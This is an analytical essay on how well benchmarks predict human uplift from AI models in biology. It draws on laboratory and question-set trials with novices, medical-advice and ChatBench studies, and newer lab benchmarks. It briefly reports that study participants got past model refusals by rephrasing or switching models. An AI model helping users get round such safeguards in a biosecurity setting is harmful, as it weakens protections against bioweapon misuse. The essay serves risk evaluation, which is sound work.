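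The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the models gave no help. If they gave modest help that the trial was too small to detect, a larger trial with the same models would find it. A trial of the same size with better models could still miss a real improvement, and would probably miss one as small as the forecasters expect by 2030.

Chance doesn't explain why the effect wasn't large, though. The pooled analysis, which uses far more of the data, still gives an upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task, well below the ratios on written tests. Most likely, the models gave a modest benefit, limited by wrong advice and weak prompting, and the trial was too small to measure it precisely. It's harder to say how much hands-on skill mattered, because Hong and colleagues didn't test it separately.

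Repeating the trial and changing only the models wouldn't separate these explanations. If success rose, the new models might have given better advice or been easier to use. Researchers could tell the difference by giving old and new models to separate groups and training half the people in each group with laboratory examples. They would need more participants, or tasks that more participants can finish.

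### Which measurement is misleading?

One reading is that the tests exaggerate the risk. They show that models can answer experts' questions, and people wrongly inferred that novices could use the answers. Luca Righetti writes in his post for METR that the trial suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had thought from benchmark results alone. Hong and colleagues likewise conclude that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate a model's effect on laboratory work.

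Both also worry about the opposite error, that the trial understates what a determined user could do. Righetti points out that such trials measure a model's capability together with participants' ability to use it. Many participants may learn slowly, and other developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The trial's participants worked only 20 hours a week and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions. Someone set on causing harm could spend a year on the work and check every answer with several models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

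Other features of the trial probably made success easier. Staff provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants do each task separately instead of combining them into one project. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they also lowered the standard for success at producing a virus, because participants had received only small amounts of some materials. All this raises success in both groups, so we can't tell from it whether the measured uplift is too high or too low.

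The limits on outside help are another example. Neither group could send emails, use messaging apps or post questions on forums. Someone planning an attack might do all of these, so the trial's success rates may be too low. But the restrictions also meant that only the AI group could get an answer to a specific question. People who can ask a biologist may gain less from a model, so the restrictions may have increased the measured uplift.

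For an average novice in mid-2025, the evidence favours the first reading. People who expected a large jump in laboratory success from expert-level scores were wrong, at least about how many more people would succeed. The trial is much less informative about the most capable and persistent users, because only four people with models completed the core tasks. A developer that wants to allow for such users can't treat 2.62 as a ceiling, since it is an upper estimate of the average effect.

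### Novices and trained biologists

Novices may also be the wrong people to calibrate against. Someone with a few years in a laboratory already has much of the hands-on skill, knows what to ask and can reject some bad answers. They may be stuck on one problem that a model can solve. If so, models would become dangerous in the hands of trained people first, and a trial with novices would give a late warning. Past attackers have had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

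Novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so a model that helps all of them could add more danger than one that helps a few specialists, even if each novice is much less likely to succeed. Specialists may also have less to learn from a model. OpenAI defines its High threshold in terms of help for novices, which is what a trial with novices measures. Such a trial can't replace one with experts for the Critical threshold, which concerns help with new threats.

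The participants lacked practical experience, but they weren't complete beginners, since half were studying biological subjects. Comparing them with the biologists in Anthropic's trials doesn't show whether experts gain more from AI, because the participants worked in a laboratory while the biologists wrote plans.

A laboratory trial with trained biologists would help, and Active Site mentions PhD students as a possible next group. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Experts also differ widely in skill, which makes small groups difficult to compare. Having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, would reduce that problem.

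The choice of trial participants could also change how well the tests appear to predict uplift. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are the kind a working virologist would ask, so scores may predict a model's usefulness to virologists much better than its usefulness to undergraduates. If developers calibrated the test only against novices, they might discard it as a poor predictor even though it predicted uplift well for the people most able to misuse a model.

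## Why do people using a model often score below the model alone?

Hindustan Times reports that novices with access to models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The gap is surprising because a novice could paste each question into a model and copy the answer. Part of it comes from comparing different models. The rest is accuracy lost when a person uses a model instead of the model answering alone. To predict uplift from a test score, a developer needs to know how large that loss is and whether it is the same across models.

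### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The 28% comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They recruited two groups of novices. The first group was ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, communications and psychology, who worked through six question sets over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The second group was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python. Each usually did one long task on a computer, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do it with or without models.

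Participants had plenty of time. They could spend an hour and a half on a multiple-choice question, four to six hours on a harder written one and up to 13 hours on the longest task. Every half hour they submitted their best guess and said how confident they were.

The main odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Since the control group's accuracy was about 5%, that interval implies an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27% with models, or an uplift ratio between 2.4 and 5.3.

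| Task set | Time limit (hours) | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Model alone (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | – | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 | – | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) | – |
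| ABC-Bench (one of three tasks) | 5 | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Models also helped on World-Class Biology (the eighth set) and on the robot task in ABC-Bench. Nobody in either group scored on the third ABC-Bench task.

Models helped on every set except Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts. The researchers had given every participant the research paper the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this left little for a model to add, since people only had to interpret the paper, not find it.

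Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Extra time isn't enough by itself, because novices with 90 minutes and the internet scored only 5.1% on the virology test. But an expert with 90 minutes might have scored well above the experts' 22%.

The gap between the model's score and its users' scores varied a lot across tests. Novices with models got about half the model's score on the molecular biology test and about 70% of it on LAB-Bench, and they matched the average model on the pathogen test. Some of this variation may arise because the molecular biology and LAB-Bench figures appear to compare novices with the best model instead of the average one. Even so, a developer can't safely predict how people will score with a model by reducing the model's own score by a fixed percentage.

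On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because the set had only 18 questions. A score of 27.8% would mean five correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 51%. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants found the exact questions posted online.

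### Which models the novices used

The study can't separate one model's effect from another's because participants with models could switch freely between o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. If o3 users had done better, it could have been because o3 was more helpful or because more skilful people chose it. The study therefore provides one data point for calibration, the uplift from a mix of models that participants chose themselves.

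The models that scored 55% to 61% on the virology test weren't in that bundle. It did include o3, which had scored 43.8%. The novices scored about 16 points below o3, roughly half the 27-to-33-point gap that the newspaper's figures suggest. Even this comparison is approximate, because the novices answered only 60 of the test's 322 questions.

The lack of partial credit probably makes the remaining gap look larger. A novice who gets a fully correct answer from a model and then changes her mind about one statement loses all credit for the question. She is much less likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one, because she would have to find and fix every mistake. If novices had started with o3's answers, changed 37% of the correct ones to wrong ones and corrected none of the rest, they would have scored 27.7%.

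### How correct answers get lost

Most participants didn't simply copy. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the participants' notes and mark certain behaviours. It found that 80.5% had asked a model directly for an answer at least once, 83.1% had tried to check what a model told them, and 51.9% had been unsure which of several models to believe. (These percentages probably don't count individual people. They are all multiples of 1/77, and the study had 57 participants, so some people may appear once for each task set they worked on.)

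Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions where the models were obviously right. But it is what we would expect if novices often rejected good answers from the models.

Others asked for something slightly different from what they needed. One participant asked a model to write out a procedure, then compared the answer options with it. This left some of the judging to the participant, who knew much less than the model. Another complained that a model had looked for the best option when the task was to find every correct one.

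People were also bad at knowing when they were right. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

Refusals probably explain little of the loss. The notes of 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is weak evidence that they had no trouble, but more people would presumably have complained if refusals had been a major obstacle.

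### A trial of medical advice

A larger trial, in medicine, shows more clearly where correct answers get lost. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public written scenarios about someone with a medical problem. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to rely on whatever they would normally use at home.

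Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models alone made the right decision about care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group. A developer who had seen only the 94.9% figure would have expected a large uplift.

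The transcripts show that information was lost both when people described their scenario to the model and when they used its reply. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, well below the rate for models that could read the full scenario, and people had often left out important facts. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told the model about severe stomach pain after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave the same answer. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, people didn't always include it in their final answers, only about a third of which contained one. The models often offered more than one possibility, and users had to choose between them.

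Bean and colleagues also replaced members of the public with simulated patients, language models instructed to play the part. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict human users' failures. A language model given the scenario probably reports the symptoms more completely than a person does and recognises the right answer more easily. Unlike some later simulators, these were not trained on real users' conversations.

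All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But the study's design suits calibration better than that of the Scale AI and SecureBio study, because each participant used one known model. With more models, researchers could plot uplift against the model-alone score on the same task.

### Success as a chain

We can treat success with a model's help as a chain of four steps:

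$$P(\text{success})=p_{\text{ask}}\times p_{\text{correct}}\times p_{\text{adopt}}\times p_{\text{do}}$$

- $p_{\text{ask}}$ is the chance that the person asks the right question and includes the facts the model needs.
- $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that the model answers such a question correctly.
- $p_{\text{adopt}}$ is the chance that the person accepts the correct answer.
- $p_{\text{do}}$ is the chance that they manage to carry it out.

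Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the chance of success is about 20%. A test of the model alone measures only the second step, so the model scores 90%. A perfect model would raise people's success only from 20% to 22%, while doubling their chance of carrying out the answer would raise success to 40%.

A better model can also improve the user's steps. If it asks for missing facts, $p_{\text{ask}}$ might rise to 0.95, and if it explains its reasoning clearly, $p_{\text{adopt}}$ might rise to 0.9. Success would then be 31% even if the model's answers were no more accurate. This gain is much bigger than perfect answers would bring, but a question set would not measure it.

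The formula doesn't yet give uplift, because people without a model sometimes succeed too. Suppose that anyone who doesn't get the answer from a model has a chance $w$ of finding it by searching the internet. If $s$ is the product of the first three steps, then

$$\text{uplift ratio}=\frac{p_{\text{do}}\,[\,s+(1-s)\,w\,]}{p_{\text{do}}\,w}=\frac{s+(1-s)\,w}{w}$$

The chance of carrying out the answer cancels out of the ratio between the success rates with and without the model. With the invented values, $s$ is about 0.5. If $w$ is 0.3, 26% of people succeed with the model and 12% without it, a ratio of 2.2 and a difference of 14 points. If everyone could carry out the answer perfectly, the difference would grow to 35 points, but the ratio would still be 2.2.

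Poor hands-on skill may not explain why the uplift ratio was so much lower in the Active Site trial than on Zhang and colleagues' written tests. It would reduce the number of successes in both groups, but if it reduced them by the same proportion, the ratio wouldn't change.

The ratio could be lower when searching is more useful. In the example, it is more than 10 if $w$ is 0.05 and 1.5 if $w$ is 0.5. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that a web search could answer, so novices with only the internet were bound to do badly, which makes the ratio on that test very large. In a laboratory, an instructional video can solve many of the problems a beginner runs into. This difference may explain part of the fall in the ratio.

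The chain leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do. Someone who follows bad advice may lose days they would otherwise have spent on a better method. A high $p_{\text{adopt}}$ therefore helps only if the person rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

### When people add something

The model-alone score can also underestimate how well people do with the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). People with AI still generally did better than people without it, so an uplift trial would have recorded a benefit.

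The average hides how much the result depended on whether the people or the AI were better, which matters for calibration. The combination beat both when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A little algebra shows why this might happen. Suppose a model is right with probability $m$. When it is right, the user ends up with the right answer with probability $k$, and when it is wrong, the user still gets to the right answer with probability $r$. People with the model then succeed with probability

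$$h=m\,k+(1-m)\,r$$

A strong model leaves its user few mistakes to fix and many correct answers that she could wrongly change. A user who keeps 90% of a model's correct answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones would score 41% with a model that is right 30% of the time, 11 points above the model alone. With a model that is right 90% of the time, she would score 83%, 7 points below the model alone.

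In this example, the slope of $h$ against $m$ is $k-r$, so each extra 10 points on the model's score raises the user's score by 7 points. The slope is 1 for someone who copies every answer and 0 for someone who ignores the model. The same test can therefore predict uplift well for one group of users and badly for another, even if the model and the questions don't change.

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used AI systems older than today's chatbots, so the size of the average loss may not apply to them. But the pattern fits newer results in medicine and molecular biology, where the models were much better than the people, and the people using them lost many of the models' correct answers.

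Trained biologists should have a higher $r$ than novices because they can spot more mistakes. But in Anthropic's trial of virus reconstruction, plans by biologists using Mythos Preview had about as many critical failures as plans by the model alone. The trial showed no sign that expert judgement added a lot, although the groups were tiny, so the biologists may have made a contribution too small to detect.

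When working with a model, people can contribute persistence more easily than judgement. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, two of the four models tested alone on Long-Form Virology refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or switch to another model. This is probably why novices with models beat the average model on this set. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and had to mark one section of their work on fewer criteria.

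Persistence may help with ordinary questions too. On the question sets, the models had to answer without back-and-forth, whereas people could keep working for hours. On most task sets, the scores of novices with models rose as they spent longer, while the scores of those without models hardly changed. Scale AI notes that the advantage of having models often grew over time. A short trial could therefore understate what a patient user gets from a model.

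The most obvious thing a person can contribute is physical help. In an experiment from SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions for a kit, told it where the materials were and sent it live photographs of a laboratory robot. The assistant's job was to supply what the model couldn't see or touch, so the setup didn't depend on the assistant knowing what to ask.

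*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study, raises the related possibility that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Neither study tested this. In the invented chain, if outsourcing raised $p_{\text{do}}$ from 0.4 to 0.9, success would rise from 20% to 45%. A trial in which novices do all the laboratory work could therefore badly understate the number who would succeed, although suppliers and laboratory staff might notice a dangerous request and stop it.

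### Would agents narrow the gap?

An agent depends less on its user than a chatbot does. Given a goal, it can look up missing facts, run code, check the output and try again. The user doesn't have to think of each question or decide whether to accept each intermediate answer. Bean and colleagues' participants lost most of the correct answers at those two steps.

If an agent could finish a computer task with the same 90% reliability, and the user left its work alone, the 0.7 would drop out of the invented chain and the chance of a correct result would rise from 50% to 72%. In a laboratory, where someone still has to carry out the work, success would rise from 20% to 29%. Agents should therefore narrow the gap most on tasks done entirely on a computer.

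That case for the agent is optimistic, because a long task gives it more chances to go wrong, and a user who can't judge one answer is unlikely to find a mistake in a finished design. She may also forget to mention a constraint at the start, and the agent may not ask about it. The agent could therefore still score much lower on a real user's vague request than on a well-specified test.

There is little direct evidence either way. The closest thing to an agent in the Scale AI and SecureBio study was Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report from a single request. Participants used it on 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. They chose when to use it and could send it only one request an hour, so they may have saved it for the hardest questions. Even a clear difference in scores therefore wouldn't show that the tool had caused it.

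A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot or an agent built on the same model, give both groups the same tasks, and also run the agent alone. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Active Site made this comparison. Recording how skilled participants were with AI would also help, because agents may help weak prompters most and do little for people who already get good answers from a chatbot. Joe Torres of Active Site told Hindustan Times that researchers still lack good data on whether AI has the greatest effect when used by laboratory experts or by "AI power users".

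Until someone runs that test, developers should be careful about applying results from chatbots to agents. An agent may take over the steps where the novices went wrong with chatbots. If it does, a developer who assumes that users will score as far below the agent alone as the novices scored below the chatbots alone will underestimate the uplift.

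## Can better automated tests come closer to human results?

An automated test might predict uplift better if it included more of what happens in a trial. Test designers have tried having a second model play the user, running the tested model's work in a real laboratory, and building tasks from laboratories' experimental records. All three make the test more like the trial, but simulated users are the only method that researchers have checked closely to see whether the scores also come closer to people's results.

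### Real users on known questions

Researchers need results from real users to judge a simulated one. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. For each question, it measured how well people and a model each did alone, and how well people did with the model.

Their main study recruited 650 online workers. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others had to try each question themselves first. Participants could write whatever they liked to the chatbot, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer.

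The models also answered every question 50 times by themselves. In the usual benchmark format, the model replies with a single letter. In a second, free-text format, the model gets the question without further instructions and replies as it would to a user, and GPT-4o then extracts the answer from the reply. Averaged over the subjects and the two models, the single-letter scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points. The free-text scores differed by 10, so an easy change to the test removed about half the error.

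The remaining error could still mislead someone comparing the two models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on the free-text test, but its users beat Llama's users by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and by 5 if they tried the question first. A ten-point lead on the test thus corresponded to a lead of about two to four points among users. With only two models, we can't tell whether a third would fit the same pattern.

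Most of the loss with GPT-4o happened before the user had a right answer to accept or reject. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but the user got wrong. In 64% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the user a wrong answer or no clear answer. The user had often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out information needed for a mathematics problem. Only 34% of all conversations fit the assumption behind benchmarks, which is that the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

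### Training a model to play the user

A simulator that asked questions the way people do might reproduce much of this loss. Chang and colleagues built a simulator that receives the exam question and writes a first message to the tested model. It then reads the conversation so far and either writes another message or, if the conversation has settled the question, chooses an option. Its accuracy over many conversations is the prediction of how real users will do.

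They used GPT-4o as the simulator, first without any extra training. They then trained it on the real conversations for 60% of the questions, so that it learned to send the messages users had sent and choose the options they had chosen, including the wrong ones. For the other 40%, they compared ten simulated conversations per question with the real results. They also tried IQA-EVAL, an earlier simulator that relies on written instructions alone.

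| Prediction method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average miss (points) | Llama: correlation | Llama: average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

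Training the simulator raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before training, it rarely made the mistakes real users make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical trial had the same problem.

The trained simulator's gain is smaller when measured against the free-text test, which needs no simulator. The simulator was clearly better for GPT-4o, but for Llama the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 and the average error fell by three points. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variation between questions unexplained. Some of that is noise, since many questions had only a handful of human answers, but noise can't account for most of it. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if users had been exactly as accurate as the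 model alone.

A developer with a new model can't yet rely on these correlations, because they compare questions, not models. The researchers trained the simulator on conversations with both GPT-4o and Llama, then tested it on new questions with the same two models. A more relevant check would leave one model out of the training data and test how well the simulator predicts people's results with it. For example, it could test whether a simulator trained without GPT-4o conversations would still predict that a 25-point lead shrinks to between 5 and 9 points.

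The simulator also predicts people's accuracy with the model rather than uplift, which is how much the model improves their accuracy. People may do well on an easy question with or without the model. The free-text score had a correlation of about 0.45 with users' accuracy but only about 0.27 with uplift. A developer who wants to predict uplift therefore also needs to know how people do without the model. Chang and colleagues fitted a formula that combined people's accuracy without the model and the model's own accuracy. Its correlation with users' accuracy was 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether users had to try the question first. That is close to the trained simulator's result, although only the simulator was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

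### The habits of yesterday's users

A trained simulator copies the people in its training data, who in this case were online workers using models from 2024 to answer exam questions for small bonuses. Someone who had spent weeks on a laboratory project would probably be more persistent, and a user today may be more used to sending photographs or giving a whole job to an agent.

New models can also change how people behave. For example, a new model might often ask the user for missing facts. If earlier models rarely did this, the simulator's training conversations contain few examples of how people respond. Because the simulator is given the full question, it may supply the right fact when a real user would guess or ignore the request. The simulator would then exaggerate the benefit of a model that asks good questions.

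Developers could keep retraining the simulator on recent conversations, but they would need new human participants each time. That could still be worthwhile, because a conversation about an exam question takes minutes and doesn't need a laboratory. For biology, the transcripts of the Active Site trial would be more relevant training data, but they include few people who completed all the core tasks.

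Even a perfect simulation of those conversations would show only how people ask for advice and whether they accept it, not whether they manage to carry it out in the laboratory.

### Checking an agent's work in a laboratory

Laboratory checks address a different weakness. An automated scorer may accept work that would fail in practice or reject work that would succeed. In the ABC-Bench robot task, a program normally checks the model's script in simulation. Liu and colleagues also ran scripts by o4-mini on a real robot, in the experiment where a human assistant sent the model photographs of the equipment. If the robot's software rejected a script, the assistant passed the error message back to the model but made no corrections. The researchers did this three times, and sequencing confirmed each time that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly.

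The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in the automated test, although it had the robot maker's simulation software. In the laboratory, it received every error message. Many of the errors were wrong names for equipment, and the model fixed them at the first attempt. Passing on an error message takes no knowledge of biology, so the automated score probably understated what a novice with access to such a robot could get from the model. The test's designers could correct for this by automatically returning error messages to the model.

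Three successes out of three are encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as low as about 30%. The researchers also used a commercial kit's own test sample, which is designed to work, and a different robot from the one in the simulated task.

The experiment shows that the model's scripts can work, but it had no control group, so it can't show how much more often people succeed with the model than without it. Models did help Zhang and colleagues' novices on two of the ABC-Bench tasks, but the novices worked only on a computer.

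Laboratory checks can also cover open-ended work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. This is strong evidence that a model's ideas can work in practice. But the figure measures the improvement in the procedure, so it can't be read as an uplift ratio. A novice with the same model might never ask for the changes or might fail to carry them out.

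Testing every output in a laboratory would lose the speed that makes automated tests attractive. A developer could instead test a sample of outputs, including some that the program passed and some that it failed. If the laboratory results matched the program's pass/fail results, the developer could rely on the program for the rest. That would validate the scoring, but the developer would still have to find out how scores relate to uplift.

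### Tasks from laboratory records

Novices in a laboratory need help with problems as they arise, such as a failed experiment or an unclear image. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, because researchers select what they publish. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but says models still fall short in some respects.

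BioBasicsBench should be closer to the Active Site trial than a quiz is, since participants in the trial also had to interpret their own results. But after interpreting a result, a person must still decide what to do next, and a test by the company Gamow Labs suggests that models are much worse at this than at interpreting results.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed when a laboratory faced a decision, but isn't told which evidence matters. It must choose a next step, and its answer is graded against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

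GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, four of the five agents designed the experiment that the laboratory's answer put first, but ranked it second.

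Reilly and colleagues then picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hints pointed GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had, without giving the answer. Astra got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from 33% to 64%. They ran each task with its hint only once, but five correct decisions are unlikely to be luck when no agent had got any of them right before.

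The hints suggest that the model's usefulness could depend heavily on who is using it. One hint told the model to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. A trained scientist might well give that instruction, but a novice probably wouldn't know it was needed. If so, the model-alone score would underestimate what an expert could get from the model, and two models with the same score could differ in how much prompting they need. Test designers could measure this by running every task with and without such a hint.

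GPT-6 Astra shows a similar weakness in choosing on MedChemBench, an OpenAI test with 99 medicinal chemistry problems. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that the model gets 83.3% of the available credit overall and 95.4% for reconstructing molecules, but only about half for selecting compounds and predicting their numerical properties. These parts use different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer who used the overall score to predict uplift would be relying partly on the model's ability to reconstruct molecules, when a user may most need help deciding which ones to test.

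The source of the records matters too. MedChemBench draws on published papers and patents, and OpenAI can't rule out that models had seen them in training. LabBench uses laboratory data that models are unlikely to have seen. However, its makers reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, so the scores partly reflect how hard they chose to make the test. They also sell such tasks, so they benefit from showing that current models do badly on them.

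LabBench has no human baseline either, so nobody knows whether another team of biologists would meet 40% of the criteria or 90%. That matters because a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one. The laboratory may have chosen an experiment because it was cheap or its staff had done it before. A model that proposed a better one would lose marks, even though its advice might help a user more.

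### When models share mistakes

Written advice is hard to score with a simple program, so developers often use other models as graders. This works badly if the grader makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading. Plausible but wrong advice was a serious problem for novices in the Active Site trial, and a grader that makes the same mistakes will give that advice full marks.

The LabBench results show how much models' failures can overlap. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. If they had failed independently at their average rates, they would all have missed only about 59. Some overlap is normal because some criteria are hard for every agent, but the overlap is still a reason to doubt that one model will reliably catch another's mistakes.

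Using several graders helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three graders wrongly accepts a bad answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will accept a bad answer about 10% of the time. If they are all fooled by the same answers, the rate stays at 20%. Graders might also be more lenient towards models from their own developer, which could change how models rank on the test without any change in how much the models help people. Experts could measure these errors by marking a sample of the answers.

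Some tests avoid the problem by using only questions with checkable answers. BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic test described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, has 99 questions about real, noisy datasets. One example is identifying which organ a sample came from. The answers come from known facts about the data, and each question's author had to show that the data contained enough evidence to answer it. Up to five experts tried each question. For 76 of the questions, at least one expert found the answer. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on those and 29.6% on the other 23.

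A model with an average like 29.6% can be much more useful to some users than to others. On most of the questions that people could solve, the model was right in all five attempts or in none. On the rest, it was typically right in only one or two. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each independent attempt, someone who can recognise a correct answer has an 83% chance of getting one within five attempts, while a novice who can't, and so picks one of the five at random, still has a 30% chance. Reporting how consistent a model is across attempts would therefore help developers predict uplift for both groups.

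### Why realism isn't enough

A more realistic test can be a worse predictor of human results. In Chang and colleagues' study, the untrained simulator resembled a person using a chatbot much more than a bare exam question did. But for both models, its results correlated less strongly with real users' accuracy than the free-text test's results did, and the gap was large for Llama (0.39 compared with 0.61). The simulator became the better predictor only after the researchers trained it on human data.

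Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* says it is unclear how closely performance in a simulated laboratory tracks performance on real data. OpenAI says its MedChemBench results don't establish whether models can improve laboratory decisions. Tests that use real records are more likely to cover the right skills, but a novice may still be unable to use the model's answers.

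Developers could begin checking the new biology tests without running another trial. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did. If both models are still available, researchers could run them on BioBasicsBench and LabBench. If Sonnet 4 scored well above Opus 4 on a test, or the two scored about the same, that would be a good reason to doubt that the test predicts uplift on planning tasks, even if it looked realistic. A higher score for Opus 4 would be only weak evidence for the test, since a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

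## How quickly do trial results go out of date?

Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 will be useful for checking new tests for years, because it is about two particular models. Old trials are harder to use for deciding whether to release a newer model. Nobody has tested that model on people, so the developer has to judge how much of an earlier result still applies.

### One trial and the models released around it

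The Active Site trial took more than a year, so it must have begun by about February 2025. Participants worked in the laboratory from late June to late August, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. Before publishing, they needed approval from an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which considered the ethical risks of releasing the results.

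The Epoch Capabilities Index roughly measures how much models improved in the meantime. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

| Date | Stage of the trial | Best model available | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | Preparation | o1 | 143 |
| 26 June 2025 | First session | o3-pro | 148 |
| 22 August 2025 | Last session | GPT-5 | 150 |
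| 18 February 2026 | Publication | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156 |
| September 2026 | Seven months after publication | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

The last score comes from a later edition of the index, and scores change slightly between editions.

When the trial began, participants could use o3, which had come out in April and scored 147 on the index, less than half a point behind the best model. By the time the results appeared, the best model was 9 points ahead of o3. The 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap, so noise in the index is unlikely to explain the gap. By September 2026 the gap had grown to 20 points, as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5.

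Delays also matter more than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a trial falls 7 points further behind in the six months between its last session and publication, compared with about 4 points at the earlier rate.

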